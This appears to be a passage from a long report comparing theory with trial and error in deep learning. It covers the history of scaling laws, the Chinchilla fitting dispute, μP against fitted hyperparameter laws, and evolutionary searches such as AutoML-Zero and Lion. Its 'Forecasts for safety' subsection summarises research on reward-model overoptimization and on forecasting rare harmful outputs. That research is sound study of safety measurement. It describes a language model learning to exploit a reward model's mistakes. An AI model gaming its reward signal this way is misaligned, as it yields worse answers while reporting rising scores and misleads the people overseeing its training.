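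For simple statistical problems the slope is easy to derive. If someone estimates a coin's bias from $n$ tosses, the typical error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ and the squared error as $n^{-1}$. In 1992 and 1993 Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues, and separately Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby, used statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with many parts, to calculate average learning curves for simple networks. They too found power laws, mostly with exponents of ½ or 1. In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues used a supercomputer to test Amari's laws on small networks. With many training examples the error fell as $1/n$, as predicted, but with an intermediate number it fell faster.

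Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, turned this into a forecasting method at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. They assumed that as the training set grows, a network's error on new data falls towards a floor $a$ while its error on the training data rises towards the same floor:

$$\text{test error} = a + \frac{b}{n^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{training error} = a - \frac{b}{n^{\alpha}}$$

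The average of the two errors is then the floor. If a network misclassifies 6 per cent of new digits and 2 per cent of its training digits, its error should end up at 4 per cent. The difference between the two errors forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, which gives $b$ and $\alpha$.

The team had a new network for reading handwritten digits and had to decide whether to spend three weeks training it on all 60,000 examples. From runs on up to 12,000 examples, they predicted that its error would be less than half that of their old network. They trained it on the full set, and its error was close to the prediction.

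Cortes and colleagues did draw on theory. They called their method more than a heuristic because calculations by Seung and his co-authors supported the idea that training and test error approach the same limit symmetrically, with exponents between ½ and 1. They also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which no theory they knew of explained.

### Fits to deep networks

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of their data, roughly doubling the subset each time. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. Error fell as a power law in the amount of training data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Better architectures lowered the error curve without making it steeper.

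The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the error at each exponent, ignoring any floor.

| Exponent | Source | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | theory | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | theory | 4 times |
| 0.35 | steepest measured | 7 times |
| 0.128 | measured, translation | 225 times |
| 0.07 | shallowest measured | 20,000 times |

A company that used the theoretical exponent of ½ to budget for translation data would have expected to need four times as much data to halve its error, but would have needed 225 times as much. Hestness and colleagues knew the theory well. They cited Amari and Seung, and in their first translation experiments they tried to match the theory's assumptions by using models of fixed size and the same measure of error. A power law plus a constant fitted the resulting learning curves to within 0.6 per cent, but the exponents were still only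 0.30 and 0.36.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together. They listed the patterns they saw, such as the error levelling off when only one of the two grows, and looked for a simple formula that had all of them. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training examples, its core is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

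They wrapped this in a second function, which they said they chose purely for convenience, to cover networks that do little better than guess. On ImageNet and a collection of Wikipedia text, they fitted the formula to models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, then used it to predict the errors of the full-sized models. The relative errors of these predictions had a mean and standard deviation below 5 per cent. They left the theoretical explanation to others.

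*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, made such curves a planning tool for language models. Its review of related work notes that power laws in density estimation and random forests (predictors that average many decision trees) may be related, but it doesn't mention the learning-curve theory of the 1990s. Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the gas laws, which people could use before anyone had derived them from the motion of molecules, and hoped that someone would find a theory from which the scaling laws could be derived.

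*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used the same core formula as Rosenfeld's group but justified it with a classical decomposition of the loss. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the loss added by training for a limited time on limited data. Theory suggested exponents of about ½ for both terms, but the fitted values were 0.34 for the second and 0.28 for the third. The theoretical exponent was based on two-layer networks for the second term and on the best possible rate of convergence for the third.

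Theory therefore suggested the right family of curves at least twice, but the wrong slope both times. Researchers had also found the formula through observation alone, three years before Hoffmann and colleagues derived it.

### An expensive mistake in the measurements

Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Two similar estimates supported this advice. When they measured the best model size directly, it grew as compute to the power 0.73, and their other fitted formulas gave an exponent of 0.71.

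The agreement was misleading. Engineers normally lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, whatever the length of training. Partway through a long schedule, the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, matching the schedule to the length of each run, and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the computing.

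They tested this by training two models, one of each recommended size, with the same amount of computing, and the smaller one performed better. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This used about as much computing as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

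Researchers didn't need a theory of deep learning to find or correct the mistake, but it wasted a lot of computing. According to a later version of the fitted formula, a model with a better balance of size and training data would have reached Gopher's loss with about half the computing. That waste should count against trial and error.

### Explanations of the slope

Most explanations of the small exponents came after the measurements. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) wrote that theory was largely lacking except for models with a fixed number of dimensions, where the error usually falls as $n^{-1/2}$ or $n^{-1}$. He built the simplest model he could that allows any exponent.

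*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* gives an explanation based on rare situations. Suppose a learner handles a situation correctly only if it has met it before, so that its error is the chance that the next situation is new. If there are $M$ equally common situations, the error after $n$ examples is about $e^{-n/M}$, which is an exponential decline. If a few situations are common and a long tail of others is rare, with the $i$-th most common occurring in proportion to $i^{-(1+a)}$, the error falls as

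$$n^{-a/(1+a)}$$

When $a$ is 1, the exponent is ½. When $a$ is 0.1, rare situations make up much more of the total and the exponent is 0.09, which is in the range Hestness and colleagues measured.

Another explanation derives the exponent from the dimension of the data. If the data lie on a 10-dimensional surface, and a network approximates its target by cutting that surface into small pieces, then halving the width of the pieces requires $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many of them. The exponent is therefore smaller when the surface has more dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues had already taken a rough version of this idea from the older work on density estimation. Other accounts derive the exponent from the eigenvalues of a kernel, which measure how strongly the kernel favours each kind of pattern. Simon and colleagues cite a 2007 study of scaling in such models, so some of this theory predates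 the experiments, although people connected it with deep networks only later.

These explanations aren't obviously compatible, and each requires measuring a property of the data. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that some of the theory applies to squared error and is hard to extend to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. The paper says it is unclear why cross-entropy follows a power law.

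### Extending the line

Suppose the floor is 1.70 (all figures here are invented). A small model trained with $10^{18}$ operations reaches a loss of 2.50, which is 0.80 above the floor, and a larger one trained with $10^{20}$ operations reaches 2.10, which is 0.40 above it. Using 100 times as many operations halved the excess, so the forecast for $10^{22}$ operations is an excess of 0.20 and a total loss of 1.90.

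But two measurements can't determine the floor. If it is really 1.80, the excesses are 0.70 and 0.30, the next excess is $0.30 \times 3/7$, or about 0.13, and the forecast rises by about 0.03 to 1.93. That error is small, but at $10^{26}$ operations the two forecasts differ by 0.07. Another run at $10^{16}$ operations would help show which floor is right, because the two floors imply losses of 3.30 and 3.43 there. This works only if the same power law holds for a model that small.

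Cortes and colleagues could estimate the floor by averaging the training and test errors. Engineers can't do this for a language model that sees each token only once, because its training loss is measured on tokens it hasn't learned from yet and so already estimates its loss on new text. They have to infer the floor from the bend in the fitted curve.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. Shortly after starting to train GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which wasn't in the training data. It fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate. This is impressive, but it is one forecast, and companies have more reason to publish forecasts that succeed than ones that fail.

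The dispute over Chinchilla shows how much can depend on how a formula is fitted to the data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and refitted the same formula.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
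| Exponent for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla | about 70 | about 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues also reported a very narrow uncertainty range, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. One of Hoffmann's co-authors found that their fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. Hoffmann's paper also rounded the data exponent to 0.28, which by itself raises the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical large dataset.

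Someone who checked the two formulas only on small models would have had no reason to prefer either. With a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both give a loss of about 2.53. At Chinchilla's size they give 1.92 and 1.97, and with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between parameters and data, they give 1.77 and 1.86.

The practical advice still held because Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in two other ways, and both agreed with the corrected fit. They had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter rather than 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant as models grow only if the two exponents are nearly equal. For each tenfold increase in computing, the ratio would rise by about 22 per cent with the original exponents and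 fall by about 6 per cent with the corrected ones.

Other fitting choices can matter as much. Hoffmann and colleagues used a measure of error that gives less weight to outliers, and found that a less strict setting made the curve fit the small runs well but predict the large ones badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little data per parameter because the formula fitted them poorly. Fitting a scaling law therefore takes judgement, but researchers can test most of these choices by holding back the largest runs and trying to predict them.

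### From loss to task performance

A small change in loss may or may not change what a model can do, which is what its users care about. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. Following the GPT-4 report, it fitted the negative logarithm of that share with a power law in pretraining compute plus a constant.

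Allowing more attempts reveals abilities that a single attempt usually misses. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100. The fitted exponent rose from 0.12 to 0.38 as $k$, the number of attempts, increased. At the lower value, ten times the compute removes about 24 per cent of the room for improvement, and at the higher value about 58 per cent. Researchers can also make performance more or less predictable through their choice of $k$, which they can't do with loss.

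On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a formula with separate terms for parameters and data fitted more closely than one based on compute alone. But the comparison covered only the measured range, where a formula with more constants will usually fit better even if it doesn't forecast better.

### Forecasts for safety

In one safety application, researchers forecast how long developers can train a model on an imperfect goal before its answers get worse. Developers often train a reward model to imitate people's ratings of answers, then train a language model to score well on it. Eventually the answers get worse even though the score keeps rising, because the language model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

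*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a second, "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. It recorded the gold score as training moved the language model away from its starting point. The distance measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

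$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The score peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it peaks at $d \approx 7.4$, and by $d \approx 20$ the model is no better than when it started. Fitting the two constants therefore gives an estimate of when to stop training.

Larger language models gained less from this training but over-optimized by about the same amount. The common precaution of penalizing movement away from the starting point didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from it. These results depend on the gold-standard model being a good substitute for people, whose judgements may have faults that another network's don't.

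*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the formula on methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since a curve fitted to one kind of training might not have suited another.

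The second application is forecasting rare behaviours. A developer might test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to people who ask billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each test question an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. It then forecasts how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. A developer can sometimes calculate very small probabilities without waiting for the behaviour to occur, for example by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful answer.

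The curve comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem is that the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can converge to only a few kinds of distribution. The forecaster fits one of these to the highest test results and extends it.

The forecast depends heavily on the slope of the tail. In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 test questions has an elicitation probability of one in ten million. If questions become ten times rarer for each tenfold increase in that probability, the riskiest of a million questions should have a probability of about one in 10,000. If they become ten times rarer only for each hundredfold increase, it should be about one in ten. Researchers have only a handful of extreme test results with which to distinguish these two cases.

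The researchers acknowledge that their forecasts come without estimates of uncertainty, that they don't check whether the extreme-value curve fits for each forecast, and that the test questions may not represent what people ask later. They suggest drawing questions from past use and updating the forecast during deployment. They also mention searching for harmful questions directly, which avoids some of these assumptions but requires others.

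The formula in this application came from general statistical theory rather than deep learning theory. Statisticians proved the main theorem in the first half of the twentieth century, so by the argument about chargeability, almost none of the cost of proving it should be charged to AI safety.

### Predicting where a curve will bend

Scaling laws are the clearest case here of experiment leading theory. Researchers fit every constant in them to data. The laws were easy to find, because a straight line on logarithmic axes is among the first things anyone would try, and they are easy to check by training the next model and comparing its loss with the forecast. The runs used a lot of computing, but a theorist would have needed most of them too, since no theory supplied the exponents.

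A defender of theory can accept all this and reply that a fitted curve doesn't show where it will stop holding. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from straight lines at large scale, but they knew that the loss had to level off because nobody can predict text perfectly. They knew this from theory, but they didn't know at what loss it would happen.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried to predict when their scaling laws would fail. In one of their fits, the loss was proportional to computing to the power −0.05. Another fit implied that the loss could fall only about half as fast if data grew as slowly as they recommended. The two curves crossed at roughly $10^{24}$ operations and a trillion parameters, so the scaling laws would have to fail by then. They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They found the conflict by comparing measurements, without a theory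 of learning, but much of it came from their mistaken advice about data. If data grow with the square root of computing, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, the two exponents are −0.050 and −0.048, and the crossing moves far beyond the original estimate.

Experiments can reveal a bend in a scaling curve only if it starts before the largest run so far. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs and got different slopes. This suggested that the best models at very large compute budgets might be even smaller than their forecasts, which left out this curvature.

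A theory could in principle predict where a learning curve will depart from a power law. For some simple learners, physicists in the 1990s calculated learning curves in which the error drops suddenly at a certain number of examples. If the power law arises because the learner keeps meeting rarer situations, the error should fall much faster once it has met even the rarest ones. And if only some components of cross-entropy follow a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* proposes, the total must depart from one once the other components make up most of it. To forecast any of these changes for a language model, people would need to know such things as how rare the rarest situations are or how large each component will become, which at present they learn by measuring.

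The reply is therefore a good argument for wanting a theory, but it doesn't show that theory has already been worth the resources spent on it here. The argument is strongest for safety, where an unexpected bend could do far more harm than a slightly wrong slope. An error of 0.05 in a loss forecast wastes money. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss may hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which technologies are about to appear.

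## Setting hyperparameters for large models: infinite-width theory against large sweeps

A scaling law gives wrong forecasts if engineers tune the small models well and the large ones badly. In the invented example from the last section, a poor learning rate that left the larger of the two measured models at a loss of 2.20 instead of 2.10 would have raised the forecast for $10^{22}$ operations from 1.90 to 2.01. Kaplan and colleagues made this kind of mistake with their learning-rate schedule.

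Trying ten learning rates on a model that takes months to train is too expensive. Some engineers instead tune a small model and convert its settings for the large one using μP, a set of scaling rules from infinite-width theory. Other groups have trained thousands of small models and fitted a formula to the best settings. Because both theory and trial and error have been applied to this problem, their costs are easier to compare than for any other tool in this report.

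### What goes wrong in a wide network

A unit in a hidden layer adds up the outputs of the $n$ units below it, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The sum stays near 1 if the weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/16 at width 256 and 1/64 at width 4,096.

Training undoes the cancellation because the gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so an update pushes all the terms the same way and the changes add up. Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. If the inputs are all 1 or −1 and the learning rate is 0.001, one step can change the sum by $256 \times 0.001 = 0.256$ at width 256, but by 4.096 at width 4,096. For a sum near 1, a change of 0.256 is useful, but a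 change of 4.096 is about four times the sum itself.

μP requires each layer's activity, and the change in that activity at each step, to stay about the same size as the network gets wider. For a hidden layer trained with Adam, this means making the learning rate proportional to $1/n$. Going from width 256 to 4,096 divides it by 16, from 0.001 to 0.0000625, and the change in the sum returns to 0.256.

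| Layer | Variance of starting weights | Adam learning rate | Learning rate from width 256 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | constant | constant | unchanged |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | divided by 16 |
| Output | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ | divided by 16 |

The embedding is a table that turns each token into $n$ numbers. Looking up a row doesn't involve a sum over the width, so the embedding's learning rate can stay the same as the width grows. A single learning rate for the whole network therefore works badly, because a rate low enough for the hidden layers of a wide network is so low that the embedding hardly learns.

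### Tuning a small model instead of a large one

Greg Yang and Edward Hu first derived μP to study how infinitely wide networks learn features. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to Adam and tested how well settings transfer.

Their largest test was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They tuned a model of width 256 with 40 million parameters, using 350 runs on 4 billion tokens each and 117 runs on 16 billion. The full model was to train on 300 billion tokens. Computing is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search cost

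$$\frac{0.04\,(4 \times 350 + 16 \times 117)}{6.7 \times 300} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 per cent of the main run. The model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and on most tasks it was about as good as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

Other differences between the models make the comparison harder to interpret. The rerun mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions, and the new model kept diverging until the researchers switched to more precise arithmetic. They lacked the resources to redo the rerun with the same precision. A smaller test on translation is easier to interpret. With the same computing budget, they could try 5 combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on one a quarter as wide. The median score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for μP. When they copied the smaller model's settings to the full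 model without μP's rules, training diverged.

Transfer is useful only if the small model is wide enough that the best learning rate has stopped changing with width, but narrow enough that a wider model would still reach a lower loss. Yang and colleagues said it was unclear why such a width should exist. According to *μpscaling small models* (2026), formal proofs of transfer still cover only simple settings.

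### Fitting a formula to thousands of runs

In 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published fitted laws that set the learning rate and batch size from total compute $C$ alone. The learning rate is proportional to $C^{-0.125}$ and the batch size to $C^{0.327}$. With ten times the compute, the learning rate falls by a quarter and the batch size roughly doubles.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, fitted separate effects of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$. Their "Step Law" is

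$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

where $B$ is the batch size in tokens. By their own account, they trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million hours on H800 processors, at a cost of over $1 million.

Li and colleagues held back one model, with a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and trained it with 120 combinations of learning rate and batch size to find the true optimum. The Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09 per cent above the best, against 0.93 per cent for DeepSeek's law. The two losses differ by less than 0.02, on a loss near 2. The test also favoured the Step Law, because Li and colleagues used their own learning-rate schedule, while DeepSeek had assumed a fixed way of dividing compute between parameters and data.

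Fitted laws can disagree even about the direction of an effect. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best learning rate is proportional to $N^{-0.222}D^{-0.351}$. With ten times the data, this law cuts the learning rate by more than half, while the Step Law doubles it. The likely reason is that the Step Law also makes the batch 3.7 times larger, which allows a higher rate, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept the batch size fixed. They also held the learning rate constant after the start of training instead of lowering it. A fitted law is therefore reliable only with the training setup used to fit it.

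### Repairs to μP

The derivation assumes that weight updates align closely with a layer's inputs, so their effects add up. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured this alignment in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* and found that it was only moderate in most layers and varied throughout training. They trained tens of thousands of models, with up to 26.8 billion parameters, to compare μP with three other sets of rules under three optimizers. All four sets of rules could transfer settings between widths. The best results with Adam came from the standard starting weights, with a constant learning rate for the embedding layer and a rate proportional to $1/n$ for the hidden and output layers. μP's starting weights for the output layer were unnecessary, although the theory had treated them as essential for feature learning.

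Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, reached a similar result. For language models trained with AdamW, they listed four differences between μP and the standard rules with a single learning rate, and tested all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate to μP's level was enough on its own to make hyperparameters transfer about as well under the standard rules as under μP, and the other three changes added little.

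Weight decay caused a different problem. In the usual version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth from updates, and the size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If an engineer divides $\eta$ by 16 as μP requires and leaves $\lambda$ alone, these relative updates become four times smaller. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 16 as well keeps them the same size.

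μP's theory calls for the smaller updates, but several groups had found that learning rates transfer well only with the second version. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, explained why. The alignment that μP assumes depends on width at the start of training but soon stops doing so, after which wide and narrow networks need the same relative updates. Weight decay then cancels μP's correction to the hidden layers. On this account the correction matters mainly early on, when it acts like a warmup, a period of low learning rates before the main part of training. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace it with a stronger explicit warmup.

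Changing a model's depth also required new rules. In 2022 the evidence that hyperparameters transfer between depths was only empirical, and transfer failed for one common arrangement of the transformer's layers. Later rules shrink each layer's contribution as layers are added, and in one version doubling the depth halves that contribution. Without such a correction, the training step can be too large. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned μP on small images with a 12-layer model and used the settings on ImageNet. The settings worked about as well as a rival method's in models of similar depth, but a deeper model showed signs that the step was too large.

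### What the computing paid for

| Study | Training runs | Tokens | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-3 test | 467 | 3.3 trillion | settings for one family of models |
| Li and colleagues | 3,700 | about 100 trillion | a formula for learning rate and batch size |
| Everett and colleagues | tens of thousands | probably over 100 trillion | a test of the theory and better rules |
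| Zhou and colleagues, fitted law | 28 | 3.4 trillion | a formula for learning rate at one batch size |

The token counts in the first row and the last two rows are estimates from the published settings. The estimate in the last row assumes one run for each listed combination of model size and learning rate.

The Step Law used about 30 times as many tokens as the GPT-3 search, mostly on much larger models, so it probably took over a hundred times as much computation. But the GPT-3 search found settings for one family of models, and a laboratory with a new dataset would have to run another search, whereas anyone can use the Step Law without one. Infinite-width theory had also had little testing in 2022, and Everett and colleagues later used about as many tokens to test and improve it as were used to fit the Step Law.

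Much of the Step Law's compute also went to checking, so a laboratory that wanted only a working formula could have used far less. The plot of the fitted law lists 1,912 training samples. If each is a training run, about half of the 3,700 models were not used in the fit. The 120 runs on the held-back case alone used 12 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues also tested the law on six shapes of one model, on other mixtures of text and code, and on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The law's settings gave a loss within 0.5 per cent of the best for the mixture-of-experts models and within 0.25 per cent for the new data.

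Zhou and colleagues did use less computing, and they compared the two routes directly. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted learning rate and once with settings transferred by an extended version of μP. They report that the fitted rate did significantly better at both sizes on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese. Measured as parameters times tokens, fitting the law took slightly less computing than one run of the 12-billion-parameter model. The search for μP's settings took about as much, or several times more if they tried every pair of learning rate and starting scale. That is far above the 7 per cent reported in 2022, because they searched on a model with 2 billion parameters rather than 40 million.

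The result is a serious challenge to μP, but it may not be a fair test of the repaired version. The paper's formula makes weight decay rise and fall with the learning rate, but the repair that Kosson and colleagues explain requires weight decay to rise as the learning rate falls. If the training runs followed the formula as printed, μP was at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues also found no benefit from giving the embedding its own learning rate, which seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli. However, the models in that search probably differed in width by less than a factor of two, too little for the embedding's rate to become far too low.

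A new optimizer requires more work for both theory and sweeps. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) had to derive new rules for Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) gives a set for mixture-of-experts models. Engineers then check the rules with a small grid search. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) did so for three architectures, starting from models with half a million parameters. The Step Law comes only from models trained with AdamW, so Muon users would need to refit or at least retest it. They may also have to refit their loss forecasts, because *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found that the scaling-law exponent changes with the optimizer in simple regression models.

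### The premises applied to hyperparameter transfer

The tuning premise is about half true. Theory gives the powers of width by which hyperparameters should scale, and engineers find the constants that multiply those powers by trial on a small model, as the method intends. But researchers needed experiments to learn which of the derived rules matter and that weight decay has to override one of them.

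Trial and error could more clearly have succeeded here than for any of the tools that came from derivations, because people ran the search and got a formula that works. They could probably have found μP's most useful rules this way too. With three kinds of layer and three candidate powers of width for each layer's learning rate (0, ½ and 1), there are 27 combinations. Testing each at four widths and eight base rates would take 864 small runs, fewer than a quarter of the number used for the Step Law. But the searchers would first have had to think of giving the layers different rates, and the theory gave people a reason to do that.

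Anyone can check a rule by training a somewhat larger model and looking at the loss, but only at sizes they have the budget to test. If a rule is wrong by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width, its error grows by a factor of 2 when the width quadruples, which may barely affect the loss, and by a factor of 16 when the width grows 256 times. Everett and colleagues warn that such errors can stay hidden until a large run that nobody can repeat, and they see this as a reason to want theory. It is a good reason, but μP's own assumption about alignment failed in long training runs, and people discovered that by experiment.

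The comparison should count more of the theory's cost here than for influence functions or integrated gradients, because μP came out of recent work on neural networks and some of the same people turned it into a tool, although they had begun with a question about feature learning. Assuming a theorist costs $200,000 a year, the money spent on computing for the Step Law would have paid for about five years of one theorist's work, which may well be less than the mathematics behind μP required. μP was much cheaper for an engineer in 2022 who could read that mathematics for free, but the sweep might have been cheaper for a funder who had to pay for all of the mathematics and wanted only good learning rates.

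## What automated search for methods has found, and at what cost

The sweep behind the Step Law had to find a few constants for a formula whose shape people had already chosen. Finding a tool like TRAK by trial and error would require searching for the formula itself. People have tried this with learning algorithms since at least 1994, when Samy Bengio and colleagues evolved a learning rule for a network of four neurons. More recent searches give a better idea of the resources this requires.

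### Starting from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave a search almost no theory to start from. The search built programs from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding, taking a sine and multiplying matrices. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Each candidate program had one part to set up the memory, one to make a prediction, and one to learn from the right answer.

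The search kept a population of programs, all empty at first. At each step it picked a few at random, copied the one with the best score, made a random change to the copy, and deleted the oldest program. In the main experiments, the score was how accurately a program told apart two kinds of object in shrunken images.

To find out how rare good programs are, the researchers also generated programs at random. Even with the search restricted to the necessary operations and the right program length, only about one in ten million beat a standard method at linear regression. For other simple tasks the figure was as low as one in a trillion. Evolution was five times as efficient as random generation at linear regression, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

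Evolutionary search also rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients. The researchers used small random networks to label the data. With only one such network, the search copied its weights into the program. With many, copying no longer worked, and the search found a two-layer network and the code to train it. But the researchers had allowed only the operations that such a network needs and had fixed the number of instructions in each part of the program, so the search only had to arrange those operations.

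The main experiments lifted these restrictions. Each ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, equivalent to about 137 years on a single core. At the stated speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core, each would have tested roughly $10^{13}$ programs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat an ordinary two-layer network on new pairs of objects. The best program classified 84.1 per cent of full-sized images correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for the network. It normalized its gradients and combined the weights from different training steps, two techniques that people already used.

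This supports the reachability premise for short algorithms that a computer can test in a fraction of a millisecond. Influence functions would have been harder to find this way because the 65 operations don't include a matrix inverse, so the search would have had to build one first. Someone could easily add it, but they would need to suspect that it might be useful.

Some of the evolved programs also had the kind of hidden defect that Rahimi and Recht warned about. They calculated their learning rate from the length of a vector, because this happened to work well on the small search tasks. It didn't work well on larger images, where accuracy could drop dramatically. The researchers had to read the code, find the faulty line and replace it with a constant they could tune.

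### Starting from a good optimizer

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used the same kind of evolution to look for a better optimizer. They let programs use 45 mathematical functions and started the whole population as AdamW. This was reasonable because the best of more than 2 million random programs was still far worse than AdamW.

Testing one candidate meant training a small model for up to 20 minutes on a TPU v2, an early version of Google's specialized processor. Each search used 100 of these chips for three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but software recognized about nine-tenths of them as duplicates. The researchers estimated the total at about 3,000 chip-days, or 72,000 chip-hours. This is less than a tenth of the processor time used for the Step Law, and the chips were much slower.

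The search scored programs on small models, and in about half of 50 searches, the programs soon began to get worse on larger tasks while their search scores kept rising. So the researchers retested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then retested those that passed on tasks 100 times larger.

The winning program still contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that did nothing useful. The researchers removed them by hand. They also noticed that the program divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the number's sign. The simplified optimizer, called Lion, is

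$$u = \mathrm{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g\big), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $m$ is a running average of past gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay. By default $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and the gradients determine only the direction.

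Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average instead of two. It cut the computing needed to pretrain some image models by up to a factor of five. On the largest language models tested, it made no difference to the loss, though average scores on other tasks were slightly higher. People had already designed optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient, and the closest of them differs from Lion mainly in how it updates the running average. The search therefore found a real improvement close to methods people already knew. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, which suggests that Lion wasn't just a lucky find.

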